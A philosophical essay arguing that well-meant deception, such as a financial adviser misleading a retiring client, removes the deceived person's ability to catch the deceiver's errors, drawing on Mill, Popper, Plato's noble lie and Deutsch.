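# How deception removes the deceived person's ability to catch the deceiver's mistakes

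## What the argument claims

Well-meant deception is deception that the deceiver believes will do more good than harm, for the deceived person or for others. For example, a doctor might soften a prognosis to spare a patient, or a government might play down a danger to prevent panic. Philosophers have long argued over whether such acts wrong the people they are meant to help. A separate argument against them is that the deceiver's judgement may be wrong, and the deception keeps the people best placed to notice the mistake from noticing it. The argument has its roots in John Stuart Mill, who held that we can trust a judgement only while others can contest it, and in Karl Popper, who held that we get rid of mistakes through criticism.

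Suppose a financial adviser, Anna, has a client, Martin, who is sixty-three and plans to retire in June. In March his pension fund loses a fifth of its value. Anna expects the news to frighten him into selling everything at the bottom of the market, because she has watched other clients do it. So when he asks how the fund is doing, she shows him the ten-year chart, which still slopes upward. She also tells him, truthfully, that the fund has grown a good deal since he joined, and he goes home reassured.

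Anna does not know that Martin's employer has asked him to stay for two more years and wants an answer by the end of the month. Martin hasn't mentioned the offer because he thinks his savings are fine and the offer is none of her business. If she had told him about the fall, he would have told her about the offer. She would then have quickly seen that her forecast was wrong, because he could keep earning while the market recovered and had no need to sell. Instead, he turns the job down and retires on less money than he thinks he has. Anna sees that he stayed calm and kept his investments, and takes this as a sign that she handled him well.

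The story holds even if Anna is careful and Martin is not especially wise. She knows far more about markets than he does, but he happens to know one thing she doesn't, and her deception has removed his only reason to mention it.

### Lying, misleading, concealing and holding back

Anna misled Martin without lying to him. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that you believe is false, intending that person to believe it. Everything Anna said was true. Philosophers call misleading someone with true statements paltering. In an example Mahon repeats, John asks Mary whether she has seen her old boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she also went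 out with him the night before. Anna could also have deceived Martin without words, by slipping the latest valuation out of his folder.

In this argument, deception means intentionally causing someone to hold or keep a false belief, whether by lying, by misleading truths or by concealment. Deception in this sense has to succeed. A lie is still a lie if the hearer disbelieves it, as Mahon points out, but it hasn't deceived the hearer. This definition is right for the argument because a lie that Martin saw through would not stop him from objecting.

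Philosophers disagree about whether concealment counts as deception. Someone who hides a newspaper page so that a friend never learns of a distant earthquake has kept the friend ignorant, but it is not obvious that the friend now believes anything false. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted this as a "negative" form of deception, while Mahon suggests that keeping a person in the dark is different from deceiving them. Withholding the valuation from Martin would clearly have been deception, because he already assumed that his fund was sound and would have gone on assuming it. The dispute matters little for catching mistakes, because a person who has no idea that there is anything to ask about is about as badly placed to object as a person who believes something false.

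Anna could also have said that there was something in this quarter's figures she would rather not go through today. This is open withholding, which means declining to tell someone something while letting them know that you are holding something back. Martin would still lack the fact, and he might well worry. But he could press her, ask someone else, or ask whether what she was withholding mattered for retiring in June. Even philosophers who are very strict about lying allow reticence. Shiffrin (2019), in *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech*, defends a prohibition on lying that covers even lies that deceive nobody, but denies that we owe others all our thoughts.

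### The premises

The argument starts from fallibilism, the view that any of our judgements may be mistaken, including those we feel sure of. A fallibilist can still act on her judgements and think most of them right, but she denies that feeling sure of a judgement proves it correct. If any judgement may be mistaken, then error correction matters a good deal. In error correction, someone notices a mistake and tells the person who made it, who then corrects it.

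1. The deceiver's judgement that deceiving is best may be wrong.
2. The deceived person often holds information that would show this.
3. They can use that information only if they know what the deceiver is deciding and on what grounds.
4. Deception takes that knowledge away.
5. So deception makes a mistake likelier to last, and this cost counts against it even when the motive is good.

A deceiver can be wrong about the facts, about how the other person would react, or about what is good for that person. Anna had the facts right but misjudged how Martin would react. She may also have been wrong about what was good for him, since she assumed a peaceful spring was worth more to him than knowing the true state of his savings.

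In real cases, it can be unclear what mistake, if any, someone made. In *What's Wrong With Lying?*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard retells a physician's story about a colleague who told a patient that he had a terrible illness and would probably die. The patient went home and killed himself, and the colleague resolved never to tell the truth about such matters again. Korsgaard allows that the news may have driven the man out of his mind, but she also thinks he may have had good reason to prefer a quick death to a lingering one, in which case the colleague drew the wrong lesson. A fallibilist should worry about the resolution itself, because it covered every later patient with a grave illness, and a patient who does not know that he is gravely ill cannot tell his doctor that he would have wanted to know.

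Across the seven studies in *Paternalistic lies* (2018), people tended to believe that those who lied to them for their own good had predicted their preferences inaccurately, though that belief may be mistaken.

### Does the deceived person really know something useful?

Martin's job offer is invented, and a critic may fairly ask how often a deceived person knows something relevant that the deceiver doesn't. In *On the Wrongness of Lies*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2021) gives a confident answer on behalf of utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on welfare. On their view, lies replace the chooser's will with the liar's, even though the chooser "has much better information about the chooser's welfare than does the liar". Sunstein (2022), in *Manipulation As Theft*, extends the point to manipulation and paternalistic coercion, which hand the choice to outsiders who lack critical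 information.

Korsgaard is not persuaded that each of us is the best judge of our own good. She argues that anyone who judges acts by their consequences has to treat good and bad as facts we can discover. If so, there should be experts on the good life, and it would be strange if each of us were the leading expert on our own. I may know best whether I am enjoying myself now, but it doesn't follow that I know best what I will enjoy in ten years or how to get it.

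Other writers support her. In *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, Fehige and Wessels (2019) tie a person's welfare to what she would want if she imagined the options fully, correctly and vividly "in a cool hour", and they observe that someone else may see this more clearly than she does. An essay in The New York Review of Books adds that people are often unrealistically optimistic about their own risks, so outsiders may be much better placed to know the probabilities.

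These are good objections to the claim that people are the best judges of their own good, but the argument from error doesn't rely on that claim. It depends only on the deceived person often having relevant information that the deceiver lacks, which can be true even if the deceived person is the worse judge overall. Martin is a worse judge of his pension than Anna, and if each had had to decide alone, it would have been better to trust her. But she decided without the one fact he could have supplied, and she arranged things so that he would not supply it.

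The argument also survives a further criticism from Korsgaard. A consequentialist who cannot show that people judge better for themselves may claim instead that mistakes are less bad when people make their own. Korsgaard replies that consequentialists are not entitled to this claim, because they care how bad a mistake is, not who makes it. She seems right, but a mistake that lasts for years is usually worse than the same mistake corrected within a week, whoever made it, and a consequentialist is entitled to care about that difference.

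### Why the deceiver cannot keep the check

A considerate deceiver has little room to find out whether she is wrong while keeping the benefit of the deception. Simpson (1992) notes in *Lying, Liars and Language* that intentional deception seems unable to succeed unless the deceiver's intention and her view of the facts stay hidden from the person deceived. Martin would need to know both to tell Anna whether she is wrong. She cannot ask him whether he would panic at the fall in his fund without revealing that it has fallen. She can ask how he would feel if the market dropped one day, and a careful deceiver would do so. But people usually answer hypothetical questions without much thought, and Martin might never think of the letter from his employer.

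Friends do this as well as professionals. Stokke, in *Paternalistic Lying and Deception*, discusses Thomas Hill's case of a woman who conceals information from her roommate to stop her from getting back together with an ex the woman thinks is bad for her. Suppose the roommate knows a side of the ex that her friend has never seen. If they argued openly about whether she should call him, she would say so. But they don't argue, because the roommate does not know that her friend is steering her decision.

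The argument is stronger in some cases than in others. Stokke also mentions police officers who tell a widow that her husband died instantly in a car crash, when they know that his death was slow and painful. She has no evidence about the crash that could correct them, and perhaps no decision of hers depends on how he died. She might correct their assumption that she would rather not know, but that is much less than Martin had to offer.

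The argument also does not assume that false beliefs always harm the people who hold them. In *Truthfulness without Truth*, Hazlett imagines Karen, a nervous tennis player who will play embarrassingly badly unless she believes, falsely, that she and her opponent are evenly matched. Playing well matters most to her, so a friend who knows all this tells her that they are evenly matched. The false belief is good for Karen, but the example works because it stipulates that the friend knows about Karen's nerves and what she wants. A real friend would only think she knew these things, and she could be wrong, since Karen might play her best when she expects to lose.

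The argument gives a reason against well-meant deception, though other reasons may outweigh it. The harm from losing the deceived person's ability to catch mistakes depends on the stakes and on how likely that person, if informed, would be to catch a wrong decision. It must be weighed against the chance that the same person would overturn a right one. Simple arithmetic can show how these factors trade off.

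### Autonomy, trust and character

The most familiar objection to lying for someone's good is that it fails to respect their autonomy, their capacity to govern their own life. Korsgaard defends a version she takes from Kant, in which each person has a right to decide what counts as good in her own case, whether or not she decides well. She compares the liar to someone who steals your voter registration card and votes in your place. Voting for the candidate you would have chosen would hardly excuse him. In the same way, a paternalistic lie wrongs you even if it gets you exactly what you would have picked.

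If the liar could be certain of being right, the argument from error would give no reason against that lie, and only the appeal to autonomy would remain. The argument from error can also apply when the appeal to autonomy does not. Korsgaard accepts that paternalistic lies may be justified when someone is severely incapacitated, for instance by insanity or drunkenness. But a drunk man in hospital may be the only person who knows what pills he took that afternoon, and deceiving him about his treatment can stop him from mentioning them.

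Two more objections go back to Mill, who thought, as Stokke reports, that lying tends to make the liar less honest and that it undermines trust. The harm to character depends on habit, so it matters little for a single lie by someone who rarely lies. The harm to trust, in its usual form, depends on somebody finding out, so a deceiver can avoid it by lying well enough not to be caught. Shiffrin's version does not depend on discovery. She holds that the liar acts on a motive inconsistent with anyone rationally trusting her, and that effective concealment would not change this.

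According to the argument from error, lying well makes matters worse because the lie is less likely to be discovered. Discovery is painful and may end a friendship or a career, but it is also the main way a deceived person regains the knowledge needed to object. If a colleague of Anna's accidentally reveals the true figures a week later, Martin can still write to his employer and take the job. If he never learns them, he loses the two years' pay, and Anna does the same thing with her next client.

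## Mill's argument that a judgement earns trust only while it can be contested

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the English utilitarian philosopher John Stuart Mill defends freedom of thought and discussion against governments and majorities that silence people. He says little about lying there, but his reason for letting people speak is a claim about when anyone is entitled to rely on a judgement. It applies to Anna's judgement about Martin as well as to a censor's judgement about heresy.

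In this chapter, Mill considers two cases. If a silenced opinion is true, people lose the chance to give up an error. If it is false, they lose the livelier grasp of the truth that comes from having to defend it. The argument about fallibility belongs to the first case.

### Silencing and infallibility

Mill argues that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility." People who suppress an opinion think it false, but they may be mistaken. If they refuse to hear it because they feel sure, they treat their certainty as though it guaranteed the truth.

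Mill accepts that nearly everyone, censors included, admits to being fallible. But he thinks few people take precautions against their mistakes, because few suspect that an opinion they feel very sure of could be one of them. Absolute rulers trust their own judgement on almost everything, since nobody around them disagrees. Other people rely on whatever their church, party or class believes, and it doesn't trouble them that they would have relied just as firmly on different beliefs if they had been born elsewhere.

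Good character does not protect a judge from error. Mill thought the judges who condemned Socrates for impiety and for corrupting the young honestly believed him guilty. His most striking example in *On Liberty* is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. Mill thought him as wise and tender-hearted a ruler as anyone could name, yet he persecuted the Christians. People usually defend a deceiver by saying that she means well and knows more than most people, but both were true of Marcus Aurelius, and they did not prevent his mistake.

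### Acting on a judgement that may be wrong

Mill then considers the objection that the chance of being wrong is no special reason against censorship, because it would count equally against any action. Governments have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, yet nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight again. On this view, we never have absolute certainty, but we do have "assurance sufficient for the purposes of human life", and a government needs no more assurance to ban a doctrine it honestly thinks harmful than to set a tax.

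The argument from error faces the same objection. A doctor who deceives a patient may be wrong, but so may one who tells the truth or one who chooses a dose. If fallibility counts equally against all of them, it gives no particular reason to avoid deception.

Mill answers that the censor assumes much more than the tax collector. He distinguishes presuming an opinion is true because everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has, from assuming it is true in order to stop anyone from refuting it. A government that levies a bad tax can learn of its mistake from taxpayers, who remain free to complain, but a government that bans a doctrine also bans the arguments that would show the ban to be a mistake. Mill argues that complete liberty to contradict an opinion is what justifies us in acting on it, and that beings with human faculties cannot have rational assurance without that liberty.

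Mill thinks that a person who has listened to the objections can act with more confidence than one who has avoided them. If Anna had shown Martin the March figures, she could then have argued as hard as she liked against selling.

Mill's answer rests on a view about why people are right as often as they are. He gives little credit to natural intelligence. On any matter that isn't self-evident, he says, ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging, and the hundredth is only somewhat better. He gives the credit to our ability to correct our mistakes through discussion and experience. Experience is not enough by itself, because few facts are clear until somebody explains what they mean. After March, Anna could see that Martin was calm, but only he could have told her about the job he had turned down.

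Mill concludes that we can rely on human judgement "only when the means of setting it right are kept constantly at hand". He notes that the Roman Catholic Church, before it makes anyone a saint, listens patiently to a "devil's advocate" who argues against the candidate. He also says we would be less sure of Newton's physics if nobody were allowed to question it. In both cases, if the objectors fail, their failure gives everyone else grounds for confidence.

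### Stephen's objection and Turner's reply

In *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), the lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen objected to Mill that a person can suppress an opinion on good evidence without claiming to be infallible. Someone who has counted the chairs in a room twice can be confident that there are twelve, whether or not anyone else is free to contradict her, without claiming that she never miscounts. Similarly, a government might have excellent evidence that a rumour about poisoned wells is false, and ban it during a riot while admitting that the evidence could be flawed. A censor may also ban a statement she knows is true because she thinks it dangerous.

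Stephen distrusted general principles of liberty. According to *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993), the foreword to a modern edition of his book, he valued liberty as a means to the well-being of society and wanted to compare the advantages and disadvantages of liberty and compulsion in each case. Someone who judged deceptions this way would ask how good the deceiver's evidence was and what the lie was likely to achieve. This is close to the expected-value defence of well-meant deception.

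Like Stephen, many later philosophers have tended to dismiss the infallibility claim, as Haworth (2007) reports in *On Mill, Infallibility, and Freedom of Expression*. Haworth agrees that the claim is open to many objections, but argues that these do not defeat the anti-authoritarian thesis at its core.

Mill defines an assumption of infallibility as undertaking to decide a question "for others" without letting them hear the other side, which he distinguishes from feeling sure of a doctrine. The philosopher Piers Norris Turner (2021), in his *Introduction* to a symposium on Mill and free speech, interprets the phrase as concerning authority. On this reading, a censor who restricts discussion of a subject indefinitely claims to know better than everyone who will have to make decisions about it later, whatever they may have learned by then. Only infallibility could entitle him to that position.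 A censor can therefore have excellent evidence and a modest opinion of himself and still assume infallibility in Mill's sense, because he restricts other people's chance to check him.

In *On Compromise* (1874), the Victorian writer John Morley held that a person can be earnestly convinced and still sense that he may be wrong, and that believing oneself infallible need not lead to intolerance. Someone who was sure he could never be wrong, but still let others argue with him, would not be doing what Mill complains of.

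Turner's reading answers much of Stephen's objection. The woman who counted the chairs does nothing wrong by being confident. She would assume infallibility in Mill's sense only if she locked the room so that nobody could recount the chairs.

Still, a fallible person may sometimes be justified in settling a question for someone else, as when a surgeon decides for an unconscious patient or a court decides for the parties in front of it. These examples weaken Mill's argument less than they seem to, since the court hears both sides and usually allows an appeal, and the surgeon can explain herself when the patient wakes. Turner notes that Mill also accepted that a society might restrict discussion in "moments of panic", and even that a temporary dictatorship could be justified in an extreme crisis if it was committed to restoring freedom afterwards.

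The word "indefinitely" therefore matters, because a ban that ends on Monday leaves people free to discover on Tuesday that it was a mistake. Similarly, hiding a surprise party until Saturday is easier to defend than a deception meant to last for good, provided that nothing important depends on the truth before Saturday. Anna had no date in mind for telling Martin about the fall in his fund, and his employer wanted an answer by the end of the month.

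### Beliefs defended as useful

Mill's opening argument, that the suppressed opinion may be true, has little force against Anna, because she already knows that what she is hiding about the fund is true. She relies on the claim that Martin is better off not knowing it.

Mill says that people in his day often defended established beliefs in a similar way, less because the beliefs were true than because society could not do without them. They hoped to avoid the charge of claiming to be infallible judges of truth. Mill replies that they were still assuming infallibility, only now about whether a belief was useful. "The usefulness of an opinion is itself matter of opinion", he writes, and it needs discussion just as much as the opinion does. A government that suppresses a doctrine as harmful can be wrong about the harm, as well as about whether the doctrine is false.

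This reply applies directly to the well-meaning deceiver. Anna believed that Martin would panic if he learned of the fall, that selling in the spring would hurt him, and that his peace of mind was worth more to him than knowing where he stood. Her expertise was mainly in what the market would do. She based her belief about panic on other clients. Whether selling would hurt Martin depended partly on whether he had other income to live on, and what his peace of mind was worth depended on what he would have done with the knowledge. All three beliefs were matters of opinion that Martin could have contested.

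Mill also replies that the truth of a belief is part of its usefulness, so a debate about whether a belief is useful cannot be fair if one side is forbidden to say that it is false. He adds that, in the opinion of the best men, no belief contrary to truth can be really useful. That goes too far, because Hazlett's nervous tennis player benefits from a false belief about her opponent, and there are probably real people like her.

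Mill can give up the sweeping claim and keep the point about fair debate, which counts even more strongly against a deceiver than against a censor. A censor could let a heretic argue that his heresy is harmless while forbidding him to argue that it is true. Mill thinks this is a poor sort of debate, but people could at least have it. Anna cannot have even that debate with Martin, because asking whether his false belief is good for him would end the deception.

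### From silencing to deceiving

Mill comes close to the subject of deception at the end of the chapter. He says the gravest offences a debater can commit include suppressing facts or arguments, misstating the elements of a case and misrepresenting the opposite opinion. But he thinks people do these things so often in perfect good faith that we can rarely call them culpable, and that the law has even less business interfering. He does not connect the remark with infallibility.

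On the interpretation Turner prefers, the discussion that Mill wants to protect absolutely is a practice with its own norms of fairness, sincerity and regard for truth. If so, a deceiver cannot appeal to Mill's chapter to defend her freedom to say what she likes. But this shows only that Mill's argument does not protect deception. Whether it also counts against deception depends on whether misleading a listener removes the same safeguard as silencing a speaker.

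Suppose a government bans a pamphlet about the water supply. The author knows what he wanted to say and that the government stopped him. He can protest, pass copies to his friends, print the pamphlet abroad or wait for a better government. His readers may hear of the ban and suspect that something is wrong with the water. Now suppose the government instead lets everyone print whatever they like but publishes false test results. Nobody writes the pamphlet, because no one outside the government knows that the water is bad.

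Mill requires more than the legal freedom to object, which the second government allows. He says that facts and arguments must come before the mind to have any effect on it, and that we may presume an opinion true only when people have had every opportunity to contest it. Citizens who trust false test results have no real opportunity to contest the government's decision to hide the true ones. The deception removes the opportunity Mill's argument depends on, and does so more thoroughly than the ban, because the banned author still knows that he has an objection.

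Deception is less thorough in another respect, because a law binds everyone, while a lie often goes to one person and leaves everyone else free to correct it. Martin might read about the market in a newspaper. Anna might also have described his case to a colleague, who could have tested part of her judgement by telling her that clients near retirement panic less than she supposed.

Mill would have wanted Anna to consult someone besides her colleague in the next office. In an 1838 essay on the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, which Turner quotes, he wrote that each person's circumstances bring their own biases and make some things easy to see and others easy to miss. He thought the people most likely to have noticed what an inquirer misses are those who do not see what the inquirer sees. Anna's colleague sees much the same things as she does. Martin sees few of them, so by Mill's reasoning he was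 more likely to notice what she had missed, but he had the letter from his employer.

### Private facts

Mill was writing about public doctrines in religion, morals and politics. Many well-meant lies concern a single fact about one person's life, and it isn't obvious that his argument covers them. He says in *On Liberty* that silencing an opinion would be a different matter if the opinion had value only to the person who held it. The "peculiar evil" of silencing, he says, is that it robs the human race, including people not yet born. Anna, by deceiving Martin, robs only him and anyone who depends on him.

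Much less is usually at stake in a private deception, but fewer people can catch the mistake. A public doctrine has thousands of possible critics, and if a government silences one of them, another may make the same objection in a different country or a later century. If Anna decides that Martin should go on believing his pension is sound, perhaps only Martin, whom she has deceived, has both the information she lacks and a reason to mention it to her.

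Mill did not think that every private truth should circulate. Turner points out that in an 1834 article Mill favoured restricting libels about people's private conduct, even when the allegations were true, because they invade privacy. This is no reason to exempt private facts from the argument, because protecting people from the curiosity of others does not justify hiding facts about their own lives from them.

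Mill had another argument for private matters, which Turner (2020), in *The Arguments of On Liberty*, traces through Mill's political writings. Mill wanted each decision to go to whoever was most competent to make it. He thought a competent adult is more likely than anyone else to judge her own good correctly in matters that concern only herself. He reasoned similarly about local government. Central officials may have greater ability and know more about governing in general, but they lack detailed knowledge of local people and things, so they should leave purely local business to local bodies. Anna is a little like the central official, because she understands pensions in general but knows little about this client's spring.

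Turner can more easily imagine Mill revising his strict opposition to paternalism in light of modern psychology and behavioural economics than giving up his commitment to free discussion. That seems right, because evidence that people choose badly for themselves would weaken the case for leaving the decision to Martin, but not the case for hearing what he knew.

### Mill's exception for the dangerously ill

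Given all this, Mill's approval of well-meant lies to the sick is surprising. It appears in chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism*, in a passage that MacIntyre (1994) discusses at length in his Tanner Lectures at Princeton, *Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers*. Mill calls the rule of truthfulness sacred but says that all moralists allow exceptions. The chief exception is when withholding a fact would save someone from "great and unmerited evil" and only a denial will keep the fact hidden. His two examples are keeping information from a criminal and keeping bad news from a person who is dangerously ill.

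Mill's exception permits a lie only to prevent serious harm, and only when the speaker cannot withhold the fact without denying it. He says we should openly recognise the exception and, if possible, define its limits, so that it does not spread or weaken people's trust in one another's word. Samuel Johnson, about eighty years earlier, was stricter. MacIntyre quotes him as saying that one may lie to a murderer who asks which way his victim went, but that it is wrong to lie to an invalid just to spare him a fright, because "you have no business with consequences."

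Mill could not take that view, since he judged actions by their consequences. But he seems to have left out one consequence. His case for truthfulness in *Utilitarianism* rests on the familiar harms to character and trust. He does not mention that the person at the bedside may be wrong about how the news would affect this patient, or that a deceived patient cannot correct her. A man with a few weeks to live might want to see his brother, or to stop a treatment that makes him miserable. Whether the truth would be a great evil to him is a matter of opinion, and Mill had explained in *On Liberty* why such opinions need open discussion. As a utilitarian he can weigh the risk of an uncorrected mistake against the distress the lie would prevent, so the two works do not strictly contradict each other. But he should have weighed it, and it makes the exception harder to justify than he supposed.

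MacIntyre finds a similar tension using a different argument. He reads Mill as holding that we reach an adequate idea of happiness only through argument with other people. MacIntyre argues that in a society engaged in that inquiry, a lie does the same kind of damage as false data in a science, and the members need a rule against lying that has no exceptions. He admits that this goes beyond what Mill said and conflicts with Mill's remarks about the sick.

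Several commentators accept that there is a tension in Mill's thought. MacIntyre also offers a partial reconciliation. We can withhold information without lying, and if we take precautions in advance, as he thinks we should, we will seldom need to lie. For instance, a doctor might ask a patient before the tests how much she wants to hear about the results. Where a lie does seem necessary, MacIntyre suspects that somebody has lacked wit, ingenuity or foresight.

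This sensible advice would take care of many cases, but a rule against lying does not by itself preserve anyone's ability to catch mistakes. MacIntyre retells a story about St Athanasius, whose pursuers met him on the Nile, failed to recognise him and asked whether Athanasius was nearby. He answered that Athanasius was not far away, and they hurried on. Athanasius told no lie, and neither did Anna when she showed Martin the ten-year chart. A misleading truth can leave the listener as unable to object as a lie would, so a doctor who wants her patient to be able to correct her has to let the patient know that she is holding something back.

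Mill's best defence of the exception is probably his demand that its limits be public. If everyone knows that doctors sometimes deny bad news to the dangerously ill, people can argue about the practice while they are healthy, and those who would rather hear the truth can press for a change. The policy then remains open to challenge, as *On Liberty* requires. But a doctor's judgement about a particular patient is still closed to challenge, because the patient cannot tell whether she is applying the policy to him. The better known the policy is, the more reason he has to doubt her when she tells him that he will recover, and he may then question her closely or ask another doctor. That would help to catch any mistake she had made, but it would also defeat the purpose for which Mill allowed the lie.

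## Popper's argument that mistakes are removed by criticism

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper applied to politics an idea he had worked out for science. People are bound to make mistakes, so what matters most is how they find them and how easily they can correct them. Popper decided to write the book in March 1938, on the day he heard that the Nazis had invaded his native Austria. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he described it as part of his "war effort".

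### Conjecture and refutation

Popper's view of science starts from a point of logic. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, because the next one may be black, but a single black swan proves that they aren't. Popper concluded that scientists make a guess, which he called a conjecture, and then try hard to refute it, rather than establishing theories by piling up evidence in their favour. A theory that survives is still a guess, though a better tested one.

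Popper thought that all knowledge grows in this way. In a passage that The Marginalian (2017) quotes, he says that human language allowed people to state things that are false, and so made criticism possible. Since then we have been able to "consciously find and eradicate our errors". An animal with a wrong idea about what is safe to eat may die of it, but a person can state the idea, hear what is wrong with it and drop it.

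Anna's belief that Martin would panic was a conjecture, and she could have tested it by telling him about the fall in his fund. Instead she misled him, and he stayed calm. He would have stayed calm whether or not she was right about him, since he had heard nothing to panic about. His calm therefore didn't test her belief, and on Popper's view she should not have counted it in her favour.

Mill and Popper were both fallibilists who valued open argument. Mill asked what entitles us to rely on a belief, and answered that others must be free to contest it. Popper thought it more useful to ask, "How can we hope to detect and eliminate error?" He said philosophers had always looked for the most reliable sources of knowledge, but such sources no more exist than ideal rulers do. The physicist David Deutsch quotes him in *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (2013), an essay in Nautilus.

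On Mill's account, a deceiver does wrong even when her judgement is correct, because she relies on it without letting the person most concerned contest it. Popper's argument finds damage only when she is mistaken, since only then is there an error to remove. A deceiver who is nearly always right therefore has a partial answer to Popper, though she would need some way of knowing that she is nearly always right. Popper's argument may still persuade a practical person more. Anna might not care much whether she was entitled to her forecast, but she would care a good deal if Martin retired on too little money.

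Popper also pays more attention than Mill to what happens after a decision. Mill wants us to hear objections so that we can act with some confidence, but Popper expects many of our actions to go wrong anyway and wants us to find out when they have.

### Reforms and complaints

In chapter 9 of *The Open Society*, Popper compares two ways of changing a society. A "Utopian" engineer draws up a blueprint of the ideal society and then tries to build it. A "piecemeal" engineer looks for the worst evils people suffer now and tries to reduce them, one institution at a time. Popper's examples of piecemeal reform include unemployment insurance, arbitration courts and changes to education. Any of these may fail, but the damage will be limited and the reformers can adjust the reform.

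Popper prefers piecemeal reform partly because the people who are suffering can judge it. Hardly anyone can tell whether a plan for an entire society would work, but people know when they are suffering, and a reformer can learn from their complaints where to start and whether a reform has helped. Popper also thinks that social measures almost never have exactly the results their authors expect. He points out that few manufacturers would produce a new engine from a drawing alone, even one by the greatest expert. They would first build a model and make small adjustments. Politicians who worked the same way might begin to look for their own mistakes instead of explaining them away.

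Someone who rebuilds a whole society cannot work like this. The project will inconvenience many people for years, so its leaders have to ignore many complaints, and they will ignore the sound ones along with the rest. *We can work it out* (Alexander, 2024) describes how Soviet planners told funeral directors how many coffins to make each year. If the plan called for 1,000 in an area where only 800 people died, they still had to make all 1,000. The planners also judged factories by how much raw material they used, so factories made chandeliers heavier and heavier, even when anyone standing under one could have seen that it might pull out of the ceiling.

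Popper took a similar view of rulers. Shearmur (2023) explains in *Popper's Open Society and Its Problems* that Popper thought it more important to ask how institutions can stop bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage than to ask, as Plato had, who should rule. He doubted that any institution could reliably select outstanding leaders, because selection tends to favour the obedient over the original. He also noted that Plato, who spent much of his life educating future rulers, had at least nine tyrants among his former pupils and associates. Popper said we should try to get good leaders but prepare for the worst ones. He valued democracy mainly because it lets people change their government without violence.

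Kuypers, in Sam's Newsletter, extends Popper's test to the other drawbacks of replacing bad decision-makers, since a peaceful process can still be slow or wasteful. By that standard Martin was in an excellent position, because he could have dismissed Anna with one letter. But that power was of little use to him, because he did not know what she had done and so had no idea he had a reason to dismiss her.

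### The benevolent dictator

Popper's argument applies even to a dictator who sincerely wants to help his people, a case he considers in chapter 9. The dictator needs to know whether his measures are having the effects he intends. But authoritarian rule discourages criticism, so he will not easily hear of complaints, and without them he can hardly find out. His kindness does not help much, because people may be just as afraid to complain about a kind ruler as about a cruel one. Popper says that Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer on democracy, had seen this difficulty a century before.

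Suppose the dictator moves some hill farmers into new villages in a valley, near a school and a clinic. Every spring the houses flood. The farmers don't dare to protest, and the local official reports that the villages are a success. But the farmers know that their floors are wet and who moved them there, and they grumble about it at home. If the dictator let them protest safely, or sent somebody he trusted to drink with them, he could learn of his mistake.

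A deceiver can get the same silence without force. Martin was free to complain to Anna, to her manager or to a newspaper, and any of them would probably have listened. He didn't complain because, as far as he knew, nothing was wrong, so sending somebody to drink with him would not have uncovered a complaint either. If he runs short of money at seventy, he will notice, but he may well blame the market or the price of heating because he doesn't know about the decision Anna made in March.

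Popper's reformer relies on people to report what hurts them, which works only if they can connect the harm with the measure that caused it. The farmers can easily make that connection but are too frightened to speak. Martin's freedom to speak doesn't help the reformer, because Martin cannot tell which measure harmed him.

The dictator's difficulty comes from losing the reports of the people he affects, and someone who affects only one person can lose that person's reports too. A dictator can do far more harm than a financial adviser, and his subjects usually cannot switch to another ruler. Popper was writing about states, and he wanted above all to prevent harm on that scale.

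### Plato's noble lie

The most famous proposal for a well-meant deception by a government is in Plato's *Republic*. Plato has Socrates describe an ideal city with three classes: the rulers, the soldiers who assist them, and the farmers and craftsmen. Near the end of Book III (414b–415d), Socrates suggests that the founders tell the citizens a story he admits is false. According to the story, their upbringing was a kind of dream, and the earth actually formed them underground and then sent them up. The land is therefore their mother, and they must defend it and treat one another as brothers.

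The second half of the story explains the classes. When the god made the citizens, he mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. Children usually inherit their parents' metal, but not always, so the rulers must promote a farmer's child with gold in him and demote a child of their own with iron. An oracle has foretold that the city will perish if someone with iron or bronze in him ever guards it. Socrates hopes to persuade even the rulers to believe this story. His companion Glaucon doubts that the first generation would believe it, but thinks that later ones might.

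In chapter 8, Popper attacks this "lordly lie" (his translation) as propaganda for a rigid class system. He calls the lie the Myth of Blood and Soil, after the Nazi slogan. He also attacks an earlier passage in which Plato compares lies to medicine that only a doctor can safely give. Plato's rulers may deceive the citizens for the good of the city, but they must punish anyone else they catch lying. Plato evidently saw that rulers need truthful reports. But honest citizens can report only what they know, and these citizens do not know that the founders invented their place in the city.

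Suppose a farmer's daughter would make a good general. Plato tells the rulers to watch for such children, though Popper argues that he withdraws this concession later in the book. But if they overlook her, she is unlikely to argue her own case, because she has learned that a god put iron in her. To object, she would have to believe that the god had made a mistake or that the rulers had invented the story.

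Richard Crossman, another critic of Plato, thought the story was propaganda meant only for the ruled and that the rulers would be fully enlightened. Popper replied that Plato twice expresses the hope that the rulers will believe it too, at least after a few generations. He thought Plato wanted this because it would strengthen the ruling class and help to stop political change. If the rulers believed the story, there would also be nobody left who could correct it. A ruler who knows the story is false can notice that it is doing harm and give it up, but his grandson, who believes it, will think he is following the god's instructions.

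According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classicists accused Popper of slanting his translations of Plato and missing the irony in the dialogues. In *Popper's Plato*, Klosko (1996) rejects Popper's claim that Plato believed in fixed laws of history and criticises his charge that Plato was racist, but agrees with him about how authoritarian Plato's politics are.

### Deutsch's version

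David Deutsch, best known for his work on quantum computing, develops Popper's idea in an interview on Conversations with Tyler (2021), where he argues that correcting errors is "more important than getting it right in the first place". He criticises libertarians who think they already know what society should look like in a hundred years, because whatever they set up, he says, will contain errors.

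He goes further in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a scene where Socrates talks with the god Hermes. A line from the scene, reproduced on Quotewise, raises the possibility that all of morality follows from a single rule, "not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes".

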